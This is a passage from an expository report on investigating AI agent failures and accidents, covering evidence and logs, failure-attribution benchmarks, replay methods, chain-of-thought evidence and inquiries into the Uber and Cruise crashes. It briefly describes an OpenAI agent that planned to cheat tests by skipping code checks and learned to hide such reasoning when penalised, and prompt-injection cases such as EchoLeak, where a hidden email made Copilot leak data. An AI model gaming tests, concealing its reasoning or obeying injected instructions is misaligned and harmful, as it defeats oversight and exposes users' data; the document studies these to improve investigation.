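METR's list of publications up to 5 November 2026, about eight weeks after Anthropic announced the agreement, includes no result from the incident inquiry. The list includes two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings, but these are separate from the inquiry. METR has less reason than Anthropic to stop at a cause that Anthropic can fix, but it will depend on Anthropic to carry out any changes it recommends to the company's training or testing.

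## What records and analysis tools can show about an AI failure

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives its investigators both transcripts and interviews with employees, which reveal different causes. A transcript can show what a model did when it encountered signs that it was on the real internet. It can't show why nobody had checked the partner's test environment, which an employee may be able to explain, though employees probably can't explain the model's behaviour. An investigator who has only one kind of evidence will tend to stop at the causes it reveals, whatever their purpose or accident model.

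A search can run out of evidence because nobody made a record, somebody deleted the record, or another organisation holds it and won't share it. Split ownership of records is a particular problem with AI agents. In the database case, the firm has its own access logs and emails, the vendor has the training records, and the cloud provider knows why its system carried out the deletion without a delay, so none of them could trace all eight factors alone.

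### What each kind of evidence reveals

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, the feedback it received, its system prompt and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as an unclear request, a tool with too many permissions, or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are failures by the agent to notice, understand, decide or act properly. The paper uses "cognitive errors" only for observable behaviour and doesn't assume that agents think like people.

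They say investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools to find out which factors contributed. The activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, not just the model. The table applies this approach to the database case and adds interviews and emails to their list.

| Evidence | Causes it can reveal | What stays hidden without it in the database case |
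|---|---|---|
| Action log (commands, tool results and times) | Harmful actions, tool faults, missing safeguards | Which command deleted the data, and whether the cloud provider's system gave a warning |
| Full transcript, with everything the model received | Misread or missing information, malicious instructions | Whether anything the agent saw marked the database as live |
| Chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers) | Stated assumptions and plans | Whether the agent noticed the similar names and went ahead anyway |
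| System prompt and user's request | Vague or conflicting instructions | Whether the developer's request could have meant either database |
| Settings and change logs | Excessive permissions, faulty scaffolding, a recent model update | Who granted the permissions, and when |
| Model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or access to the same model version | Tendencies that recur when the investigator varies the task | Whether the agent often guesses or did so only once |
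| Training data and reward records | Behaviour that training encouraged | Why the model guesses when it could ask |
| Staff interviews and emails | Deadlines, skipped reviews, mistaken beliefs | Why the firm never tested its backups |

The omission of interviews matters because Ezell and colleagues modelled their framework partly on HFACS, the aviation scheme whose highest level is organisational influences. Their own categories, however, have no obvious place for a deadline or a skipped review. An investigator who followed the framework would find the agent's excessive permissions, which the framework covers under tools, but would have no reason to ask about the two-week rollout. Ezell and colleagues say their list of factors is incomplete.

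A vulnerability called EchoLeak shows how missing records can end a search for causes. In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem, but its public notices did not detail how the attack had worked inside the system. Ezell and colleagues could establish that Copilot's scaffolding had not filtered out the malicious text, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The two failures would probably need different training to fix, and an outsider would need the model's inputs and reasoning to tell which had occurred.

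Such records may not last long. As of May 2025, Anthropic kept its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an incident needs further investigation. This works well for harm that people notice at once, such as a deleted database, but less well for harm that takes months to appear.

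### Failure attribution as a stop rule in software

A transcript can run to hundreds of steps, so developers increasingly use AI models to read them. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research did this after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Much of the research concerns failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the task for systems in which several AI agents take turns to act, and many later researchers have adopted this definition.

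Write τ for a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later actions change accordingly. Call the new run τ(i,t). The mistake is a decisive error if correcting it turns failure into success:

Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

A run can contain several decisive errors. If C(τ) is the set of all pairs (i,t) for which Δ(i,t) = 1, the answer is the earliest of them:

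(i\*, t\*) = the pair in C(τ) with the smallest t

The definition combines the counterfactual test with a stop rule. Of the mistakes that pass the test, the software reports the earliest. Unlike most of the stop rules the Swedish investigators described, this one is explicit, so anybody can check whether a tool follows it.

### A five-step example

Suppose the coding agent in the database case is a team of three agents (a planner, an operator and a checker), and the run fails if the firm loses live data.

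| Step | Agent | Action | Mistake? | Would correcting it save the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Estimates that the test data takes up 2 gigabytes, when it takes up 20 | Yes | No |
| 2 | Operator | Lists the firm's databases | No | |
| 3 | Planner | Takes the production database for the test copy | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the deletion without looking inside the database | Yes | Yes |
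| 5 | Operator | Sends the approved command | No | |

Here C(τ) contains (planner, 3) and (checker, 4), so the definition returns (planner, 3).

Other rules give different results for the same log. In one method Zhang and colleagues tested, an AI model reads the log one step at a time from the beginning and stops at the first mistake it finds. It would stop at the planner's estimate, which did not affect the outcome. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch an error and misses it, they attribute the failure to that agent, so their rule would return (checker, 4).

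Even the original definition leaves some room for interpretation. Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". They presumably mean that the agents continue from the corrected state, but then somebody has to judge what the agents would have done. Taken literally, the phrase means that correcting step 1 would also repair steps 3 and 4, which would make the harmless estimate the decisive error.

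The definition cannot return the agent's permissions on any reading, because i must be one of the agents in the system and t must be one of the steps in the run. The engineer who granted the permissions is not one of those agents and did so before step 1. Narrower permissions would have saved the data just as surely as a better choice at step 3, so they pass the counterfactual test, but C(τ) cannot include them. The same is true of the manager's deadline, the vendor's training and the untested backups. Software that applied the definition perfectly would never report any of the last six factors in the original list.

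This limit is sensible for Zhang and colleagues' purpose, which was to tell developers which component of a system to improve. Their human annotators also explained each label in plain language, and those explanations could mention permissions. But treating the agent and step as the cause of an accident is a problem, because the software would have returned an agent and a step however badly the firm had set up the system.

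### The labels behind the accuracy figures

To test automated attribution, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. The runs involved questions that required web searches, files and calculations. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling each run with the agent and step responsible for the failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these through discussion.

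Discussion produces a single answer but hides how much people disagreed. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts worked independently on 289 similar runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 56.1% were marked by only one and 16.2% by all three. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and regards writing code as a mistake, while another accepts either approach. Rasmussen's point that causes depend on what the analyst considers normal therefore applies to AI transcripts too. However, the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so they may have agreed more about the most serious mistake than these figures suggest.

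Researchers sometimes remove failures from a dataset before anybody labels them. For *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, a 2026 paper on failure attribution, researchers collected 100 failed runs and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. That is reasonable for testing a tool that looks for agents' mistakes, but the dataset can't show how often agents are to blame, because every remaining failure was caused by an agent's mistake.

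Other failures remain in the dataset with a doubtful label. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the text of the Who&When runs for crashes. In 26 of the 58 runs from one hand-built system, the model provider's content filter had shut down the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these runs, the human label names an agent other than the orchestrator. That agent may well have made a serious mistake earlier, but a label that consists of an agent and a step can't record what the filter or the software did.

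### How well software finds the step

With GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues' best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, compared with about 21% for random guessing. A different method was best at naming the step, and it was right in 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guessing. All these figures are averages over their test conditions.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the highest scores of 2026. A model first maps how information passed from step to step, and the method then uses this map to trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. On Who&When, the method identified the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the exact step in 52.7%. The same model found the step in only 17.9% of runs when it read the whole log at once, so much of the improvement came from the method.

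DeFA did better still on 300 text runs from a newer dataset called Who&When Pro, getting 80.3% of steps correct. According to *ReCast* (2026), a paper on another attribution method, the dataset's creators made its 12,326 failed runs by taking successful runs, inserting one error into each, and keeping those that failed as a result. The correct label is therefore much more certain than a human judgement about a natural failure.

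But inserting an error can leave its own traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier on the words in individual steps of Who&When Pro. Without comparing steps, it found the faulty one in 95% to 100% of runs from the two systems that recorded their reasoning. In one of these systems, the written reasoning nearly always stopped at the inserted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. On another dataset, a similar classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones.

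These shortcuts don't explain DeFA's result, because it relies on general-purpose models. When Xu and Gao moved the point where the reasoning stopped, models without special training lost at most 9 percentage points, while models trained on the dataset's labels lost between 31 and 99. But a score on inserted errors is still weak evidence of performance on natural failures in long runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of failed software engineering runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide where to start reading, but too unreliable to settle who or what caused an accident.

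### Failure taxonomies and incident databases

A failure taxonomy sorts failed runs by type of failure, such as "incorrect verification". MAST, one of the best known, has 14 types, which its developers derived from 150 runs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that MAST's developers also found verification failures in many successful runs. Poor verification in a failed run may therefore not be the reason that run failed.

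Taxonomies also limit which causes an analyst can report. The 18 types in Who&When Pro all describe what agents do, covering perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination. Choosing the right type is also difficult. DeFA identified it in at most 41.0% of the 300 runs, even though each contained a known, deliberately inserted error.

Widening the taxonomy doesn't necessarily help. Wang and colleagues' scheme had a category for human and organisational control, which included approvals, policies and accountability. They had Claude read 95 failed runs in full and identify where each fault began. It traced 13 faults to the stage where someone sets the task's goals and permissions, but none to human or organisational control. These were test runs with little organisation behind them, so there may have been no such faults to find. But Claude had only the transcripts, which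 were very unlikely to show a rushed approval or an ignored policy.

Counts of failure types can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of simulated attacks on agents and found that 84.9% of the successful ones had reached the agent through responses from online services. The people who built the collection had delivered 84.6% of all the attacks that way, so the count mostly reflected their choices rather than a weakness in how agents handle such responses.

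Public incident databases have a similar problem. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw on news articles, and others, such as AVID, depend on public or voluntary reports. Ezell and colleagues note that these databases lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. They are useful for tracking which industries have incidents and what kinds of harm result, but readers can seldom use an entry to trace causes further than the journalist or the company did. The OECD monitor's summary of the PocketOS deletion, for example, stops at the agent's mistake.

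The technical causes in these databases are also broad. The AI Incident Database lists "distributional bias" as the cause of offensive remarks by Luda, a Korean chatbot. Ezell and colleagues say that with more information an investigator could check, for instance, whether the instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers had introduced the bias. They also cite an example from Paeth and colleagues (2025) in which the same vehicle has two accidents while driving itself, one after it brakes unexpectedly and the other after it misidentifies a stop sign. A database could file both under the same harm and technical cause, although engineers would need to fix different things.

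Developers have the missing information about their own systems. They have little incentive to publish all of it, but governments can require them to report it. A 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked developers to report the "chain of events" behind a serious incident and include a root cause analysis. Those terms suggest a simple linear model of accidents, and Ezell and colleagues observe that the EU had not said how to do the analysis or what evidence to use.

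### Replaying a run

Anyone who names a decisive error from reading a transcript is guessing what would have happened without it. For some causes, an investigator can test that guess. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that before claiming that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour, researchers should restore the run to an earlier point, change only that thing, and let the agent continue.

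One replay proves little, because AI models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the investigator of the database case restores the run to step 2 a hundred times with the original database names and a hundred times with clearly different ones. The agents delete the production database 40 times with the original names and 4 times with the new ones. The names matter, but most of the replays with the original names end safely, so the real run was partly bad luck. In their definition, Zhang and colleagues treat the corrected run as either a success or a failure and don't specify how often it must succeed. If a correction prevents the loss in 70% of replays, somebody has to choose a threshold for whether it counts as decisive.

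Restoring a run exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, with a fixed script in place of an AI model. Copies restored from the same state always behaved alike, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. An investigator who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was accurate. The saved states had omitted the position of the random number generator, and once the researchers included it, every copy matched the original. The divergences never changed the final result in this experiment, and the researchers did not test how they would affect an AI model.

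An investigator outside the vendor may not be able to replay a run exactly, because the model runs on the vendor's servers and can give different answers to the same input. They can still compare many replays if the vendor keeps the old model version available. So far, replays have improved failure attribution only slightly. In Chen and colleagues' tests, software identified 30.3% of steps correctly, and 33.3% when it could also rerun the system from suspicious steps.

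Replays can test causes that failure attribution leaves out. The investigator could rerun the database case with narrower permissions to see whether the deletion still goes through. To test whether the vendor's training contributed, someone would have to train a second model differently, as Anthropic did after the Mythos 5 incidents.

### What a chain of thought can show

The written reasoning in a transcript strongly influences anyone who analyses it. When Xu and Gao removed it from one set of runs, three AI models became 42 to 46 percentage points less accurate at finding the faulty step. The errors in those runs had been inserted and were unusually visible in the reasoning, so the effect is probably smaller for natural failures. Still, an analyst who relies this much on written reasoning needs to know whether it reflects what caused the action.

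A model's chain of thought sometimes shows what led to a failure. Ezell and colleagues describe research by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which an OpenAI agent planned in its chain of thought to cheat on a test by skipping checks of its code, and then did so. But Baker and colleagues also found that penalising a model for such thoughts could teach it to hide the behaviour. How far to trust a chain of thought therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model, which an outside investigator may not know.

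Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' stated reasoning does not always match what led to their answers. They studied older models, so their result doesn't establish how often the mismatch occurs in current ones. An investigator can still check a chain of thought against behaviour, as Anthropic did when it replayed the Mythos 5 incidents. The replays cast doubt on the model's written belief that its targets were part of an exercise.

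The same check would work in the database case. Suppose the planner wrote "this must be the test copy" before choosing the production database. The investigator could rerun the step with "production" in the database's name. If the agents then stopped, the mistaken belief would be a plausible cause. If they usually deleted the database anyway, the investigator would have reason to look at how the vendor had trained them.

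### What richer logging adds

Chen and colleagues provide good evidence that investigators need better records. They collected 220 failed runs with complete records, including the instructions and messages that each agent had received. When they hid this information and left only the agents' outputs, as in Who&When, the share of steps that software identified correctly fell from 30% to 17%. They also estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone.

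Better records can also help investigators look for causes outside the run. Ezell and colleagues want developers to log every change to a model's training data, feedback and scaffolding, so that an investigator can see whether a recent update introduced the problem. Analysts can also learn more from the records they already have. For each of their 95 runs, Wang and colleagues asked where the fault began and which kinds of safeguard could have caught it. In 35 runs, restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

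But complete logs of what agents do don't remove the need for judgement. Even with Chen and colleagues' full records, software missed about 70% of the decisive steps, and the experts studied by In and colleagues disagreed although they all had the same logs. Such logs also leave out decisions people made before the run. A firm that records every command but not the reasons for its permissions will have thousands of lines about its agent and no record of the deadline. Having so much more material on the agent could even draw investigators towards it, although none of these studies tested that.

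To make the deadline easier to find, the firm would need to record who approved the permissions, which reviews they skipped and why, and when somebody last restored a backup. An investigator would still have to interview the people involved, because a manager may not write down the real reason for a decision. The investigator could not examine the vendor's training unless the vendor shared its records. Ezell and colleagues warn that privacy rules, confidentiality agreements and uncertainty about legal liability discourage organisations from keeping and sharing such information.

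## Who commissions an inquiry and whom they appoint

Investigators can use only the records that somebody has the power to obtain, and that power usually comes from whoever ordered the inquiry. The same person or organisation normally writes the terms of reference, which set out the investigators' questions, dates, powers and limits. These terms determine which causes the investigators may trace, and sometimes how far, before anyone has seen much of the evidence.

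Investigators seldom state their stop rules, but an inquiry's terms of reference are written down, so anyone with access to them can see what was outside its scope. Readers who skip them can easily mistake the answer to a narrow question for the cause of the accident.

### What the commissioning party controls

Suppose the board of the booking firm in the database case hires a consultant. If the board asks why the agent deleted the production database, the consultant will spend most of the time on the agent and its permissions. If it asks why the firm lost its data, the backups matter just as much. If it asks whether anyone broke company policy, the consultant may never mention the backups, because the firm had no rule about testing them.

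The dates an inquiry covers can also exclude causes. An inquiry into the day of the deletion would leave out the two-week rollout, and one that began with the rollout would leave out the vendor's training, which came before it. The budget also limits an inquiry, since ten days' pay might cover reading the logs and interviewing four people, but not rerunning the agent hundreds of times.

The board also chooses the expert. A security engineer would check the permissions without prompting, but probably only someone who has trained models would ask how the vendor rewarded the agent for stopping to check. The board controls access only in part, since it can hand over its own emails but not the vendor's records. It also decides whether to publish the report, publish a summary or keep everything confidential. Because the board reads the draft first, a consultant who hopes for more work from the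 firm may write with that in mind.

A board can use all of these powers in good faith. If it needs the service running again by Monday, it has a good reason to ask a narrow question. But the board's purpose, whether to explain, to blame or to improve, still shapes the investigation through the terms of reference. Even a consultant with no stake in the result may therefore stop investigating where the board would have stopped.

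### The aviation arrangement

ICAO's Annex 13 takes most of these decisions away from the companies involved. The country where an aircraft crashes must start an investigation or delegate it to another country. The investigating authority must be independent and has unrestricted control over how it conducts the inquiry. The annex aims at prevention, and it recommends keeping any proceedings about blame or liability separate from the investigation. The investigating country must also publish the final report, within twelve months if possible.

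Companies still take part in the investigation. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the airline's home country, can each appoint a representative, who may bring advisers from the companies involved. The authority gets help from the people who know the aircraft best, but they don't decide which questions the authority asks.

Governments still control the budget and the number of staff. Cedergren and Petersen interviewed six representatives of the Scandinavian boards, and all of them mentioned a shortage of resources. None of the railway sections had more than four dedicated investigators. The boards were permanent and independent and did not assign blame, yet few of the causes they reported concerned regulators or government. Even a board that is free to examine the government may have no investigators who know how to do so.

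The United States has a similar arrangement for transport, including road accidents. Congress has charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency established in 1967, with determining the probable causes of accidents and recommending improvements. Its regulations describe investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties", and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. The NTSB investigates AI only when an AI system is involved in a transport accident, as one was in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

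### Three inquiries into the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. This is the collision researchers later used to compare methods of analysis. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second or less before the impact. The police, a prosecutor and the NTSB all examined the crash.

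The police were already considering a charge of vehicular manslaughter when they applied for a warrant to search the car's audio, video and data the day after the crash, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). They calculated that an attentive operator could have reacted 143 feet before impact and stopped about 42.6 feet short of Herzberg, and concluded that the crash would not have occurred if the operator had been watching the road. According to Courthouse News, they also noted that Uber did not tell its test drivers when they needed to take control. This suggests that the company may have contributed to the crash, but the police didn't need to pursue it to decide whether the operator had been negligent.

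The local prosecutor, the Maricopa County Attorney, stepped aside because his office had previously worked with Uber. The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, said she accepted the case "for a charging decision only", according to the Phoenix television station ABC15. In March 2019 she found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Her office gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Phoenix New Times reports that she then sent the case back to Maricopa County to consider other charges, because clearing Uber had removed the conflict of interest.

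Polk also thought the video of the collision probably did not accurately show how the scene had looked. Fortune (2019) reports that she recommended hiring an expert to work out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", and when. An expert with those instructions could do excellent work without learning anything about how Uber supervised its operators. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

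The third inquiry produced the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB sent specialists in highways, vehicles, company operations, human performance and onboard recorders. They agreed with the police that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But they also sought to explain the operator's distraction, which they called a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people who supervise a reliable machine gradually stop watching it.

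The investigators then traced the crash back to the company itself. Uber had originally put two people in each test car, but switched to one in the autumn of 2017, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, and it retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash. They attributed the lack of oversight to an inadequate safety culture, which included a shortage of staff with a background in safety management.

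Other causes lay in the software. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid one. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash, and left that braking to the operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other.

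| Inquiry | Question | Main evidence | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe police | Did somebody commit a crime? | Video, phone use and stopping distances | The operator's distraction |
| Yavapai County Attorney | Should anyone face charges? | Evidence collected by others | No charge for Uber; further review of the operator |
| NTSB | What caused the crash, and what would prevent another? | Vehicle data, interviews, company records and state rules | Uber's safety culture, and state and federal oversight |

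The NTSB's formal statement of probable cause makes its findings look closer to those of the police than they were. Its first sentence gives much the same answer as the police did, that the operator failed to monitor the road and the automated system. Uber's failings appear afterwards as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

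The recommendations better show how far the investigators went. The NTSB addressed two of the six to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials, and one to Uber. The statement of causes does not mention NHTSA, although the NTSB found NHTSA's voluntary safety assessments inadequate. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, criticised NHTSA more directly in a separate statement.

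### Two firms hired by Cruise

In Tempe, public bodies with different powers investigated the crash. After a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, one company commissioned two separate inquiries. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her, stopped for an instant, then drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her underneath.

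Cruise staff met officials the next day and played, or tried to play, a video of the whole sequence, but in several meetings they didn't mention the dragging. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit, partly because of that omission. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the following day to review its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical root cause. In January 2024, Cruise filed the law firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission and attached a redacted copy of Exponent's report (Cruise 2024).

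Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Much of their report covers who knew what and when. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials began. The lawyers found that Cruise's leaders became fixated on correcting media reports that blamed their car for the first collision. They attributed the failure to inform regulators to poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" mentality, and a misunderstanding of the company's duties. They did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead anyone.

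Exponent's engineers inspected the car, went through its recorded data frame by frame and questioned Cruise's engineers. They explained the dragging as follows:

1. The car lost consistent track of the pedestrian after the Nissan hit her, and just before the impact its laser sensors could see only her raised leg.
2. The collision detection system relied on this poor tracking and wrongly concluded that she had hit the side of the car.
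3. For a side collision, the software called for a stop in the outermost lane. A frontal one would have triggered an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on.
5. It stopped when a mismatch between its wheel speeds put it into a fault state.

Exponent named the second step as the root cause of the movement after the collision and listed the tracking and map errors as contributing factors. It also concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable, because the car would have needed to start braking at least 0.78 seconds earlier, roughly when the pedestrian landed in its lane.

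Neither firm examined why Cruise had put a car with these faults on the road. Exponent's conclusions don't explain why the map was wrong, who should have checked it, or why the software let the car move off without establishing where the person was. Answering these questions would have required a review of Cruise's safety processes, which both firms excluded from their scope.

### What else Cruise's terms left out

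Cruise gave Quinn Emanuel unlimited access to its employees and documents, but the law firm still could not interview some witnesses. Cruise carried out large layoffs on 14 December, during the inquiry. The lawyers learned only afterwards of two remote operators who, according to notes from an earlier internal review, had noticed the car moving after the impact. One declined an interview and the other didn't reply. Several contractors who had been at the scene were also unavailable. Quinn Emanuel did not consider the missing interviews essential, because it had other evidence.

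The lawyers did not interview the regulators either, so they reconstructed the disputed meetings mainly from Cruise's documents and its employees' memories. Cruise called the work a "third-party review", while Quinn Emanuel called it an internal one. Both descriptions are defensible, since the lawyers were not Cruise employees but Cruise was their client.

*On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's, and almost nothing about how the two companies dealt with each other. Quinn Emanuel wrote in a footnote that Cruise largely operated independently of GM. That may be a fair reason to leave GM out, but readers have little evidence to check it against.

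Control over publication was also divided. A judge at the utilities commission ordered Cruise to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to a settlement motion due by 30 January. In a later letter to regulators, Cruise presented the release as its board's decision in favour of transparency. Cruise waived legal privilege (the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential) for the report and for its in-house lawyers' communications about the accident up to 3 November. The waiver did not cover its outside law firms, consultants or GM. Exponent's redactions, which Cruise said protected business information, removed much of the technical reasoning behind its conclusions.

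Cruise set narrow terms for its inquiry, but others asked wider questions. Axios reported in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) that the company was also cooperating with investigations by two California agencies, NHTSA, the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Expertise or the question

Cruise gave the two firms different questions, so we cannot tell whether the lawyers found failures of management and the engineers found failures of software because of what each profession knows or because of what each firm was asked. The three bodies in Tempe also differed in both profession and question. The same problem weakens Svenson and colleagues' dialysis case.

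Quinn Emanuel did not evaluate Cruise's safety processes, explaining that people with engineering and technical safety expertise were better placed to do so. Cruise had already hired engineers from Exponent, but they excluded the subject too, so a lack of expertise can't fully explain why neither report covered it. Time may have played a part, since Exponent wrote that its schedule did not allow it to evaluate every relevant aspect of the software.

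Exponent's specialists in human factors, the study of how people perceive and act in their work, considered whether a reasonable human driver could have avoided the pedestrian and whether such a driver would have carried on after hitting her. They could have studied the engineers who designed the collision response or checked the map in the same way, but their assignment didn't require it. The expert whom Polk recommended in Tempe would have had a similarly narrow task.

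Expertise mattered more once the question was wide enough. The NTSB's mandate allowed its investigators to look for the causes of the operator's distraction, but they needed some knowledge of how people supervise machines to recognise automation complacency. Some questions also require more expertise than others. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers could not have reconstructed what the car's sensors detected, but Exponent's engineers could probably have read Cruise's messages and established who knew about the dragging.

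In these two cases, the inquiries seem to have covered different parts of the accident mostly because they were given different questions. How well they explained those parts seems to have depended more on the investigators' expertise than on the question. Two cases are too few to show how general this is.

### Who has to investigate under current law

Most failures of AI systems are not transport accidents, so the NTSB has no role in them. The main laws on serious AI incidents in the European Union, California and New York put the first duty on the company that developed the system. The table gives the date from which each law applies and what it requires the company to explain.

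| Rule | Who has to act | Applies from | What the company must do about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that sign the code | 2 August 2025 for the underlying legal duties | Report the chain of events and a root cause analysis |
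| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models (the most powerful general models) | 1 January 2026 | Describe the incident in a short, plain statement |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | Describe the incident in a short, plain statement |

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties on high-risk systems to the two later dates, depending on the type of system. The article covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before then. It does not prescribe a method of investigation, but until providers have informed the authorities, it forbids them to alter a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would protect an outside investigator from finding that the developer had already replaced the model.

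The EU code comes closest to prescribing an analysis. The final version, published in July 2025, specifies some of the evidence to report, which partly fills the gap that Ezell and colleagues found in the draft. Developers should describe the model's outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any failure of safeguards, but they can still choose their own method. This is a mild form of "what you look for is what you find", because a developer could complete every item on the list without mentioning a rushed launch or a skipped review.

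SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require developers to report incidents. In California, developers have 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to notify an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York they will have 72 hours. Large developers in California must also publish how they identify and respond to such incidents, but the law leaves the investigation to them. Short deadlines make sense when people may be in danger, though an early report is likely to contain an early explanation, as Anthropic's first account of the Mythos 5 incidents did.

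These rules probably would not require anyone to investigate the deleted bookings database. Appointment software for veterinary clinics is unlikely to count as high-risk, and SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The firm and the vendor would each decide whether to investigate and on what terms.

### Insiders, outsiders and a standing investigator

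People who want an AI counterpart to the NTSB would give these decisions to a standing public body. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't create one. They require AI developers to report incidents to state offices, which helps states track incidents but doesn't provide investigators with the power to enter a company, collect records and choose their own questions.

A recent American precedent outside transport is discouraging. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled loosely on the NTSB, to examine major cyberattacks. Its members came from government and industry, and it could not compel anyone to provide evidence. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members while they were examining the hacking of American telecommunications companies. A body that depends on a department's goodwill and on voluntary cooperation lacks the NTSB's main advantages.

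The best argument for appointing outsiders is that they have less to lose from the findings. The NTSB could criticise Uber, Arizona and a federal regulator in one report. Quinn Emanuel also severely criticised its own client, Cruise, so a company that pays for a report does not always get a lenient one. By the time the firm reported, though, Cruise's chief executive had resigned and the company had dismissed nine executives, so the remaining managers may have had little reason to resist a finding of poor leadership. Public bodies can have conflicts of interest too, as the Maricopa County Attorney did.

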